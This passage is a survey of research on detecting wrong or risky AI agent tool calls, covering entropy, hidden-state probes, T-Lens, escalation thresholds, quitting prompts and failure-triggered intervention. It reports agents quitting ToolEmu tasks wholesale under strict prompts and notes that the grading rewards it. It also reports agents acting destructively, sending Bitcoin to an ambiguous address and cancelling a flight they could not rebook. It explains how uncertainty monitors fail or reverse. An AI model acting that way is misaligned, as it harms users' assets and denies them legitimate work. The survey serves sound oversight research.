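Standard training slightly improved accuracy but made right and wrong decisions much harder to tell apart. TRUST almost completely restored the original separation and improved accuracy further. Zhou and colleagues don't report AUROC. If the perplexity scores for right and wrong decisions formed bell curves with equal areas and the same spread, their overlaps would correspond to AUROC values of roughly 0.82 originally, 0.62 after standard training and 0.82 with TRUST. Perplexity scores are usually skewed, so these values are only a rough guide to the size of the change.

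TRUST works by making part of the reward depend on how well perplexity separates right decisions from wrong ones. Let m be the average perplexity of the wrong decisions minus that of the right ones. The method multiplies the reward for the choice of action by

c = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/0.1)).

An exactly right choice earns 3 points before this adjustment. If right and wrong decisions have the same perplexity, m is zero, c is 0.5 and the choice earns 1.5 points. It earns about 2.6 points if the perplexity of wrong decisions is 0.2 higher than that of right ones, and about 0.4 if it is 0.2 lower. Training therefore favours making the right choice and being less certain of wrong decisions than of right ones.

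The accuracy figures don't show the tradeoff between two kinds of error. Compared with standard training, TRUST reduced the rate at which the model answered directly when it should have called a tool from 24.8% to 5.1%, but raised the rate of hallucinated tool calls from 5.7% to 17.8%. An operator who worries mainly about needless actions might prefer the standard version, even though its mistakes are harder to detect.

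The model had 4 billion parameters throughout, so the experiment shows that training alone can weaken an uncertainty signal. Training may therefore explain differences between older, smaller models and newer, larger ones that have had more reinforcement learning. But the overlap test covers only one model and its choice of what kind of response to give, so it doesn't show whether the signal would change in the same way for wrong arguments or harmful calls.

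Training on mathematics can have a similar effect. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems whose answers software could check. Before training, the model generally gave higher probabilities to its correct responses than to its wrong ones. Training raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. Penalizing entropy narrowed the gap further, while rewarding entropy made it narrow less.

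The researchers traced most of the drop in entropy to tokens from attempts that scored above average, because training makes these tokens more likely. Less varied training data made the drop larger. However, accuracy kept improving when they held entropy near its starting level, and on one competition-maths benchmark the final accuracy was higher than with ordinary training. A model can therefore become more capable without losing entropy.

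Higher confidence alone doesn't show that a model's uncertainty has become a weaker warning. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. This worsened calibration, but confidence could still have ranked right answers above wrong ones just as well as before. The overlap in the TRUST experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the warning was lost than Qwen3-8B's higher average confidence.

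Some training methods reward low entropy during tool use. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* found that entropy usually falls after good calls and used this finding to design training rewards. One version gives a correct answer a larger reward when entropy fell after more of the agent's calls. This version made agents more efficient, and another improved their accuracy. But once training rewards a fall in entropy, entropy may also fall after poor calls, so operators would need to test the signal again after this kind of training.

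Instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, may also weaken the signal. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that, on factual questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for instruction-tuned ones. For 68.4% of the instruction-tuned models' confident errors, the same invented detail, such as a false name, reappeared when the researchers sampled ten more answers.

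This loss isn't universal. Functional entropy worked well in Bouchard and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 models, which have also had extensive later training. Those tests used a different task and a different way of grouping samples, so a signal that fails on factual questions might still work for code.

### Doubt settled before the call is written

Reasoning can also move uncertainty earlier in the output, so that an agent has chosen which account to pay before it begins the payment call.

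Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *SPORK*, measured how early tool calls become predictable. They wanted to start slow tools before an agent had finished reasoning, so they made a copy of Qwen3-32B begin a tool call at various points in the reasoning and checked whether that call matched the one the original went on to make. At the start of the reasoning, the copy named the same tool as the original 75–99.6% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

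On GAIA's research tasks, the predicted arguments exactly matched those in the agent's actual call in 7.6% of cases at the start of the reasoning, 61% after four fifths of it and 97.5% at the end. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the actual call, even when that call is a mistake. The results therefore show that reasoning settles nearly all the details before the call begins, but not whether those details are right.

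The early copies' uncertainty about the choice of tool was still informative on GAIA, where the average probability of the tool name's tokens was 0.90 when the prediction matched the later call and 0.46 when it didn't. In a customer-service test without extended reasoning, the average was about 0.98 in both cases. A monitor could therefore try measuring uncertainty before the reasoning is complete, but a choice that changes during reasoning isn't necessarily more likely to be wrong, because the agent may have corrected itself.

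There is better evidence that reasoning makes uncertainty a weaker warning sign in models that answer questions about images. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) compared answers with and without reasoning, using a ranking score in which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on a set of visual maths problems from 64% to 70% but lowered the score for answer-token entropy from 0.41 to 0.17. A version of the model trained to reason reached 80% accuracy, and the score fell to −0.06.

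To find out why, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 general-knowledge questions where the reasoning mentioned the final answer. They masked every mention in the reasoning, kept the final answer the same and recalculated its probability. The ranking score for that probability was 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Masking the answer raised the score to 0.48, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. This is strong evidence that much of the extra confidence came from the answer already being in the reasoning. The results were less clear on maths, where random masking also disrupted the steps of the solution.

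Agreement among repeated answers was more reliable, though not on every task. On the maths problems, its ranking score rose from 0.35 without reasoning to 0.68 with it, and to 0.77 in the reasoning-trained model. Each sample includes a new chain of reasoning, so an answer that looks certain within one chain may change in the next. But on a test of identifying pet breeds, where reasoning didn't improve accuracy, the score fell from 0.53 to 0.26.

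The loss also depends on how developers trained the model. *When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) asked models whether objects were present in images and tested whether entropy could identify false "yes" answers. Answer entropy had an AUROC of 0.90 in the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B but 0.49 in the reasoning version. Entropy during the reasoning was still somewhat informative, at 0.65. In GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, answer entropy had an AUROC of 0.72 and reasoning entropy had 0.76. These comparisons include only 34 to 51 false answers per model, so the exact values are uncertain, but the fall from 0.90 to 0.49 is large.

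Text-only models also show signs of uncertainty during reasoning. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter model's uncertainty about its final answer stayed high while it explored different answers, then dropped abruptly. Answers were highly accurate after the drop, so the model's certainty was usually justified. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found higher entropy in faulty parts of the reasoning than in valid ones, and the entropy stayed higher after the first error. In Chakrabarti's factual text, by contrast, entropy recovered almost at once.

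How uncertainty changes during reasoning may be more informative than its final value. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), the calibration error of token probabilities rose from 0.19 at the first reasoning step to 0.31 at the eighth. The total fall in entropy was almost unrelated to whether the answer was right. But answering only when entropy fell at every step raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points and still covered 74% of the questions.

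Agents complicate this further because they receive new information between stretches of reasoning. In the *AlphaDiana* tests, runs with more tool calls had lower entropy under the OpenClaw harness, whether they succeeded or failed. Under OpenCode, entropy in failed runs was highest at around four calls. The same model's uncertainty can therefore appear to fall as it makes more calls in one harness but not in another. If reasoning makes a larger agent's tool calls look certain, switching reasoning off or measuring uncertainty earlier should restore much of the warning signal.

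### Longer tasks and less consistent failures

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found evidence against one conclusion the findings above might suggest, that larger models will increasingly fail in the same confident way every time. They ran each model at least 30 times on most questions and split its errors into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which differs between runs. Chakrabarti measured a different kind of variance, which compares possible tokens at one point in a single answer.

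For example, suppose a coding agent's work passes a test in 6 of 10 runs. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 0.4. The average result is 0.6, which is 0.4 short of a perfect score, so the squared bias is 0.16 and the remaining 0.24, or 60% of the error, is variance. An agent that fails the test every time has an error of 1, all of it bias. Its results never vary, so checking whether repeated runs disagree would reveal a problem with the first agent but not with this one.

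Hägele and colleagues call the variance share "error-incoherence". They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on tasks that included science questions and software changes, and found that errors became less coherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder tasks tend to take longer, but difficulty didn't fully explain the result. When they split the runs on each question or software task into longer and shorter halves, the longer half had less coherent errors despite similar average accuracy.

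The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more coherent on easy general-knowledge questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate an optimisation procedure step by step. Larger models made smaller errors, but bias fell faster than variance, so variation between attempts made up a larger share of the remaining error.

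These results may be compatible with *Too Consistent to Detect*, which found that repeated errors make up a growing share of mistakes as models get larger. That study used short questions, on which larger models may eliminate many uncertain mistakes and leave the consistent ones. Long, difficult tasks have more points at which two runs can diverge. If this explains the difference, disagreement between samples would become a weaker warning for simple calls as models grow, but remain useful for harder work.

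More variable failures don't necessarily make single calls easier to judge. An agent can take a different path in every run and be confident at each step. Successful runs can also differ, so the share of error due to variance can't be converted into an AUROC. That share could also grow because bias falls while variance stays the same.

Variable errors are easier to correct when an operator can combine several attempts. When o4-mini's probabilities on science questions were averaged over E attempts, variance fell roughly as 1/E and bias didn't change. Ten attempts would remove about 90% of the variance but none of the errors that every attempt shares. Hägele and colleagues note that combining attempts is often impractical for agents, because an operator usually can't reset the world between them. An operator can avoid that problem by sampling ten proposed payments before making one, but the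 samples only show variation in the next call, not in the steps that would follow.

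## What internal states reveal that outputs do not

At every layer, a model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state. It converts only the last layer's numbers into probabilities for the next token. If training or reasoning makes a wrong call look certain in those probabilities, the call's hidden states may still differ from those of a correct call. Researchers train probes to detect such differences.

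### How to build a probe

In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) built a probe that reads a model's last layer at three places in a tool call: the start of the function name, the arguments (averaged over their tokens) and the closing bracket. In a payment, the arguments would be the recipient and amount.

The probe needs examples of right and wrong calls. Healy and colleagues took requests from Glaive, a collection of conversations with function calls, and removed the reference call from each. A model then wrote its own call, which they labelled wrong if its function name or arguments differed from the reference, regardless of whether the mistake could cause harm.

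The simplest probe is a logistic regression. If z is the list of numbers from the hidden state, the estimated probability that the call is wrong is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·z + b))),

where w holds one weight for each number in z, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until p tends to be high for wrong calls and low for right ones. Healy and colleagues used a small neural network instead, but trained it for the same purpose.

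A fair test of a probe uses requests unlike those in its training data. Otherwise, a probe that has seen many failed currency conversions could flag every currency conversion without detecting anything about the call itself. In *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?*, Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) split their data into 70% for training, 15% for choosing settings and 15% for testing. They tried to prevent this problem by keeping all requests with the same reference call in the same part. But requests to convert 50 dollars and 80 dollars have different reference calls, so similar requests may still have appeared in both training and testing.

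Healy and colleagues' probe caught 53% of wrong calls by GPT-OSS-20B, 61% by Llama-3.1-8B and 62% by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its accuracy for Qwen was 74%, but labelling every call correct would have scored 83%. Checking whether three samples agreed caught 79% of wrong calls for GPT-OSS, 73% for Llama and about 45% for Qwen, with almost no false alarms. The Llama figures imply different shares of wrong calls for the two methods, so the comparison may not be exact. The probe's main advantage is that it needs no extra samples.

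### Hidden states and attention in seven models

Noël and colleagues compared a similar probe, which reads eight layers instead of one, with detectors based on attention. Attention weights measure how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. The researchers treated tokens as points in a network, with stronger links where the attention weights between them were higher, and measured how well connected the network was at each layer.

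The main measure is the Fiedler value, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the matrix L = D − W, where W contains the link weights and D contains the total weight at each token. The value is zero if the network splits into separate parts. Suppose a network has two request tokens and two call tokens, with links of weight 1 within each pair and links of weight w between the pairs. For w up to 1, the Fiedler value is 4w, so reducing w from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers it from 2 to 0.2. A low value can therefore mean that the call has only weak links to the request. Noël and colleagues associate low values with wrong calls.

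They computed this and four related measures at every layer. One detector uses each layer's values separately, and another summarises how the values change across layers. The table shows AUROC on Glaive requests, with the two output-based signals scored in the usual direction, so that lower confidence or agreement means more risk:

| Model | Log-probability | Agreement of five samples | Hidden-state probe | Attention, layer by layer | Attention, summarised |
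|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 4, 2B | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Llama, 3B | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 Mini, 3.8B | not reported | not reported | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Llama, 8B | not reported | not reported | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Phi-4, 14B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

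The hidden-state probe and the layer-by-layer attention detector did far better than the output signals wherever the researchers tested both. In two cases, high confidence predicted error. Phi-4 tended to give its wrong calls higher probabilities than its right ones, and Gemma's samples agreed more often on wrong calls than on right ones. Noël and colleagues reversed the scores in these two cases and report the results as 0.66 and 0.82.

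They recommend the layer-by-layer attention detector for models with up to 3 billion parameters or at least 14 billion, and the summarised version at 8 billion. The evidence for this rule is weak because each test set had only about 110 to 150 calls, and the 95% intervals for the 8-billion-parameter model overlap heavily (0.78–0.91 for the hidden-state probe, 0.81–0.92 for layer-by-layer attention and 0.83–0.94 for summarised attention).

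The summarised detector's failure on Phi-4 Mini also needs a better explanation. The researchers blame grouped-query attention, in which several parts of the attention mechanism share data, but they also report that the Llama models use this design, and the detector worked well on those.

### Why log-probabilities did so badly

Ye and colleagues found an average AUROC of about 0.76 for the summed negative log-likelihood of a call, much better than any log-probability result in the table. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap.

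The requests came from different collections, Glaive and the Berkeley leaderboard, and the labels also differed. Noël and colleagues counted unparseable output as an error, including answers given without a tool call, while Ye and colleagues excluded malformed calls. A model can be very confident when it answers in plain text, so counting such answers as errors could lower the AUROC of log-probability or even push it below 0.5.

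The scoring method also matters. In Ye and colleagues' combined tests, summing the token scores worked better than averaging them. Noël and colleagues give no formula for their log-probability score. For Gemma and Phi-4, they calculated it by feeding text back through the model instead of recording the probabilities during generation.

A third study suggests that the choice of requests is not the whole explanation, since results can be weak on the Berkeley requests too. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) also used the Berkeley leaderboard, but averaged over tokens and counted malformed calls as errors. In models with about 8 billion parameters, perplexity had a mean AUROC of only 0.62, and results varied greatly between models, with a standard deviation of 0.22.

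The results for repeated samples are harder to reconcile. Noël and colleagues found an AUROC of almost exactly 0.5 for four of their five models. This would be expected if all five samples nearly always matched, because most calls would then have the same score. But Healy and colleagues also used Glaive and found that three samples disagreed on many wrong calls. The models, sampling settings or labels may account for the difference.

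Reversed signals also appear in coding agents. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) compared 250 successful and 250 failed runs and found that the link between entropy and failure had opposite signs in the reasoning and the action. Averaging over both could cancel out much of the signal. Log-probabilities can be useful for tool calls, but an operator should check which tokens to include and whether higher or lower uncertainty indicates risk.

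### Do probes work better in larger models?

Noël and colleagues ran a separate comparison of three Llama models to isolate the effect of size. They used about 437 requests per model and only eight layers from each. The table compares the results with those from the main test:

| Detector and test | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe, size comparison | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Hidden-state probe, main test | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
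| Attention layer by layer, size comparison | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Attention layer by layer, main test | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Attention summarised, size comparison | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Attention summarised, main test | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Noël and colleagues conclude that attention-based detectors improve steadily with model size, while hidden-state probes level off early. But the steady improvement disappears in the main test, where the detectors could use every layer. The size comparison limited the detectors to eight layers, and the improvement may appear only because this limit hurt them more in the smaller models.

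The 15% test split would contain only about 66 calls per model, and the 95% interval for layer-by-layer attention in the smallest model runs from 0.43 to 0.70. The researchers also quantized the 8-billion-parameter model, storing its parameters at lower precision to fit them in memory, so the models differed in more than size. They left log-probabilities out of this comparison, so it can't show whether ordinary uncertainty signals fade with scale.

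Yeats and colleagues tested much larger models. They trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of each call, using 70% of 750 requests, and tested them on the rest. Probes on four 70-billion-parameter models had an AUROC about 0.06 higher than probes on models of about 8 billion parameters. When set to catch 90% of wrong calls, the probes also flagged about 34% of correct calls in the larger models and 50–60% in the smaller ones.

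Perplexity improved even more, from a mean AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80. This is evidence against the idea that the signal from output uncertainty always fades with size, and it contrasts with the drop between the two Qwen models on AgentDojo. Differences in accuracy probably don't explain much of the result, because the smaller models got 84–89% of calls right and the larger ones 85–91%. But the models came from several developers and were trained differently, and each test included only about 20 to 37 wrong calls.

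Yeats and colleagues got the best results from the middle and later layers, so Healy and colleagues may have missed some of the signal by reading only the last layer.

Training may also change how well a probe works. Yeats and colleagues compared two 8-billion-parameter models made from the same base model. Probes had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 on Meta's general-purpose version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 0.72 to 0.83 on Hermes-3, a version trained to use tools. However, 37% of the general-purpose model's calls had an argument of the wrong type, compared with 5% for Hermes-3. Such errors may be easier to detect, which could also explain the gap.

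### Predicting how risky the next action is

Most probes estimate whether a call is wrong. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) instead trained a probe to predict whether an agent's next action would be low, medium or high risk. It reads hidden states from the last 32 tokens before the action, so it can flag a risky action before the agent has written the call.

The probe uses sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. This makes it easier to see what triggered a warning. Some of the features that best predicted risk responded to text about passwords and accounts.

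The risk labels came from keywords for each kind of tool. Searches and lookups were low risk, creating files and images was mostly medium, and sending messages, deleting accounts or running system commands was high. The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-20B:

| Actual risk | Predicted low | Predicted medium | Predicted high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 818 | 40 | 18 |
| Medium | 16 | 24 | 2 |
| High | 17 | 3 | 49 |

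The probe's accuracy was 90.3%, but always answering "low" would have scored 88.8%, because 876 of the 987 actions were low risk. The probe is more useful for detecting the rarer high-risk actions. It caught 49 of 69 (71%), and 20 of its 69 high-risk alarms were false. A simpler probe that read hidden states directly did better on a slightly different set of calls, catching 64 of 83 high-risk actions with eight false alarms, but its warnings are harder to explain.

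These labels don't measure harm or authorisation. Sending an email counts as high risk even if the user asked for it, while a search that exposes private information could count as low risk. Once the agent has written a call, an operator could get the risk label before execution by looking up the tool's name in the same list. The probe therefore helps mainly when an operator wants a warning before the agent writes the call.

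A second probe in the same study predicts whether a tool is needed at all. It flagged about 75% of the cases in which GPT-OSS failed to make a necessary call, an error that token-based scores can't detect. It also wrongly predicted a tool call in 23% of the steps that needed none.

### When no tool fits the request

A model may be confident that it should call a tool when no available tool can do the job. In one example, a user asks for the area of a triangle, but the only tool calculates body mass index. Gemma-3-4B calls it anyway and enters the triangle's height as a person's height.

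In *T-Lens*, Malagnino, Liang and colleagues (2026) developed a method to look for both this kind of mismatch and uncertainty. It uses an existing technique that turns a word into a direction in a model's hidden states. The researchers contrast words such as "irrelevant" and "unavailable" with their opposites to get a direction for "this tool does not fit". They then split this direction into a part that overlaps with known directions for uncertainty and a part they call applicability, which is related to concepts such as "unnecessary" and "incompatible".

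T-Lens scores a proposed call as

s = z(u) + z(a) + z(e),

where u measures uncertainty in the hidden state, a measures poor fit between tool and request, and e is the average token entropy. Each z is the number of standard deviations above the average for calls on requests that do need a tool. If s exceeds a threshold, the software withholds the call. In the triangle example, entropy alone would have let the call through, but poor fit pushed the total over the threshold.

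Malagnino and colleagues tested this on 14 combinations of models and prompt formats, using the Berkeley leaderboard. A bad call here means any call when no available tool fits. They set each threshold on separate data with the aim of blocking 5% of the calls on requests that need a tool:

| Method | Bad calls prevented | Needed calls blocked | Fully correct calls lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Lens | 56.4% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
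| Token entropy | 41.4% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| Asking the model whether its call is right | 39.1% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Summed negative log-likelihood | 22.9% | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| Semantic entropy | 20.6% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| Trained probe | 61.3% | 6.7% | 4.2% |

T-Lens performed almost as well as a trained probe without needing labelled examples of bad calls. It also records the reasons for its decisions. Among withheld calls, 76% were bad when poor fit was one of the reasons, compared with 51% when the only reasons were entropy, general uncertainty or conflicting evidence.

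To check that the two hidden-state signals measure different things, the researchers edited requests to four models. Replacing a suitable tool with an unsuitable one raised the poor-fit score by 1.5 to 5.9 standard deviations and the uncertainty score by less. Making an argument ambiguous mainly raised the uncertainty score. But T-Lens may partly detect a general signal that something is wrong, in which case "applicability" is too specific a name. Directions built from adjectives unrelated to tools, such as "happy" and "unhappy", prevented 54% of bad calls on average when put through the same process.

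The results also allow a comparison of model sizes within two families. The table shows the share of bad calls prevented when the models received the tools in an ordinary prompt; the entropy figures follow from the reported differences:

| Model | T-Lens | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 75% | 22% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 50% | 26% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 39% | 31% |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 34% | 34% |
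| Gemma 3, 4B | 55% | 32% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 56% | 46% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 70% | 47% |

Both signals were stronger in the largest Gemma model than in the smallest, but the reverse was true for Qwen. The entropy signal fell sharply between the two smallest Qwen models, then partly recovered. Neither signal in the table has a trend with size that is common across model families. Small differences between models mean little because the share of needed calls blocked also varied. For Qwen3-32B, the directions matched unrelated words such as "semicolon", which may help explain its poor result.

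### Outside the training conditions

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) found that, on interactive coding tasks, a probe on the hidden states at each action predicted whether the whole task would succeed with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for log-probabilities. This doesn't establish that probes can replace uncertainty scores, because the researchers trained and tested each probe on the same kind of task, and agents in real use meet requests and attacks that no training set covered.

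Probes often do much worse when test conditions differ from training conditions. Yeats and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.98 when trained and tested on Glaive. Their probes for wrong argument values reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 when trained on either Glaive or the Berkeley leaderboard and tested on the other. The probe that Bhandari and Lingthep trained on ordinary AgentDojo runs did worse than chance for one model under attack, while entropy still worked.

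The tool-risk probe also transferred poorly. On the Berkeley leaderboard, its predictions for GPT-OSS matched the risk labels only 47% of the time. In one trading task, it classified all five steps as high risk, including looking up an order and checking account information.

Some of what a probe learns carries over to new kinds of error. Yeats and colleagues trained probes on some kinds, such as missing arguments, and tested them on others, such as invented tools. AUROC was above 0.75 for many models, and higher for the larger ones. It is less clear whether a probe trained on question answering works on an agent. In their survey of agent uncertainty, Lin and colleagues found no study that had tested this.

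T-Lens needs no labelled bad calls, but its threshold still depends on the requests used to set it. When Malagnino and colleagues set the threshold on requests written by experts and applied it to requests from real users, T-Lens blocked 18.8% of needed calls instead of about 5%. Entropy also blocked too many, at 15.5%.

Entropy can also add information that hidden-state signals miss. On the Berkeley leaderboard, at a threshold that blocked exactly 5% of needed calls, the two hidden-state signals in T-Lens prevented 46% of bad calls on their own and 52% with entropy. On two other benchmarks, adding entropy lowered prevention by 2 to 3 points. An operator with access to a model's hidden states could therefore record both kinds of signal and test them on examples of the agent's actual work. Operators who use a model through a provider usually can't read its hidden states, so they would need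 the provider to run the probe.

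## Using uncertainty to stop, ask or send an action for review

An operator who has an uncertainty score for a tool call also needs a rule for acting on it. The software can run the call, have the agent ask the user, end the task, or send the call to a person for review. The simplest rule is a threshold, where the software runs calls that score on the safe side and holds back the rest.

### Setting the threshold

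Suppose an agent has a probability p of being right about a payment. A wrong payment costs w and a review costs r. Running the payment without a review costs (1 − p) × w on average, so the review is worth its cost when

p < 1 − r/w.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this is the best threshold if the agent's estimate of p is accurate. If a review costs 5 and a wrong payment costs 20, a reviewer should see any payment with less than a 75% chance of being right. If a wrong payment costs 500, the threshold is 99%. The threshold follows from the expected loss described earlier and assumes that reviewers never make mistakes.

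The right response to a call below the threshold depends on who can resolve the doubt. If the folder holds two electricity bills, only the user knows which one to pay. If the bill may be a forgery, an accountant may be more help than the user. Stopping makes sense when nobody can answer in time, but leaving a task half-finished can also do damage, as with the agents that cancelled a flight before noticing they couldn't rebook it as asked.

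If an agent overestimates its chance of success by 15 points, a rule that lets it act at 75% confidence or higher will let it act when its real chance is as low as 60%. Operators can correct for this using records of past calls, but only for the model and the kind of work that the records cover.

### How readily models escalate

Models also have their own thresholds for escalating decisions, which nobody chose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan or whether a Wikipedia comment was toxic. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. The prompt included a rule of thumb and how often it was right, for example that 91% of applicants with a certain credit score got their loan. The researchers varied this accuracy to estimate the level at which each model escalated half its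 decisions.

In the table, the last column applies the formula above in reverse, to show how costly an error would have to be for that level to be the best threshold:

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
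| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none high enough |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none high enough |

A value over 100% comes from extending a fitted line. It means the model would escalate more than half its decisions even if it were certain to be right. None of these levels is a mistake in itself, because the prompts didn't say how to weigh errors against escalations. But an operator who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get an agent that acts on far weaker evidence, even with all other settings unchanged.

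Model size had no consistent effect on escalation. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini escalated less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

The researchers also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated without the rule of thumb. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% against a true accuracy of 78%. But in individual conditions its estimate ranged from 38 points too low, on loans, to 27 points too high, on toxic comments. A correction based on the average would have left both errors in place, so thresholds need to be set for each workload as well as each model.

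Models can learn to apply a chosen threshold. With an error costing four times as much as a review, the right decision is to escalate below 75%. The table shows how often two models did the right thing:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 65% |
| With the cost of an error | 64% | 76% |
| With more reasoning | 62% | 73% |
| With both | 79% | 87% |

Fine-tuning worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt, calculating the expected cost and comparing it with the cost of a review. The model then made the right decision in every test except one borderline case. The tests included film recommendations, which were not in its training.

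Because the prompt supplied the accuracy, this shows that a model can learn the arithmetic, but not that it can learn to recognise its own uncertainty. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed that number, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. Some of that 84% may come from cases where the costs alone determine the answer. An agent about to make a payment usually has no such number in its prompt, so it would need a reliable uncertainty signal instead.

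### Telling agents to quit

Bonagiri and colleagues let agents decide when to quit instead of using a numerical measure of uncertainty. They ran 12 models (counting one model with and without extended reasoning as two) on 144 ToolEmu tasks. One prompt gave no option to quit, and another said that the agent could quit at any time. The strictest prompt said that the agent must quit if, for example, it could not rule out harm from any available action or needed more information to act safely. A language model graded each run for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3.

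With the strictest prompt, safety rose by 0.39 on average and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Models varied widely around those averages:

| Model | Safety, no quitting | Safety, strictest prompt | Change in helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.02 | 2.23 | −0.01 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 | 2.13 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.89 | 1.32 | −0.13 | 35% |
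| Qwen3 32B | 0.50 | 0.62 | +0.07 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.43 | +0.03 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.42 | +0.09 | 8% |

The results don't show that agents detected their own uncertainty. Bonagiri and colleagues treat quitting as a sign of uncertainty, but they didn't measure token probabilities, agreement between samples or stated confidence. All of ToolEmu's tasks are also vague or risky by design, so there were no clear, safe tasks on which quitting would have been a mistake.

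The grading also favours quitting. An agent that stops to ask about a risky, ambiguous request earns 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. An agent that quit every task immediately could therefore outscore every model in the baseline without distinguishing between tasks.

Permission to quit doesn't explain most of the gain either, since it raised safety by only 0.17. In one example, a user wants to move all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note lists two addresses. The agent wrote that this was ambiguous under both prompts. With permission alone, it still sent the money to the first address, while with the strictest prompt it quit.

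That is still useful, because adding a few sentences to a prompt takes almost no effort. Researchers could test whether agents quit the right tasks by adding a safe version of each task, as *AgentAbstain* does, and recording token probabilities before each decision.

### Predicting failure is not preventing it

An operator might prefer to correct an agent rather than stop it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict from an agent's steps whether its run would fail. On tasks outside its training data, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure passed 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its context.

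On questions that require combining several documents, undoing actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38% but left GLM-4.7's at 70%. The predictor worked well for both agents, so its accuracy doesn't explain the difference.

Let f be the share of runs that fail without intervention, g the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

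f × g − (1 − f) × d.

In a pilot with 50 household tasks, Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the time. Intervention turned about 12% of the failing runs into successes and about 56% of the successful runs into failures, for a predicted net gain of 4.5 percentage points in success rate. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 points. If the agent had failed only 40% of the time, intervention with the same effects would have lowered its success rate by 29 points.

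Intervention helps only when the failure rate f is greater than d/(g + d), which is 82% here. Most routine tool calls fail far less often than that. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot like this one before switching on any intervention. They also found that larger models did not consistently handle interruptions better.

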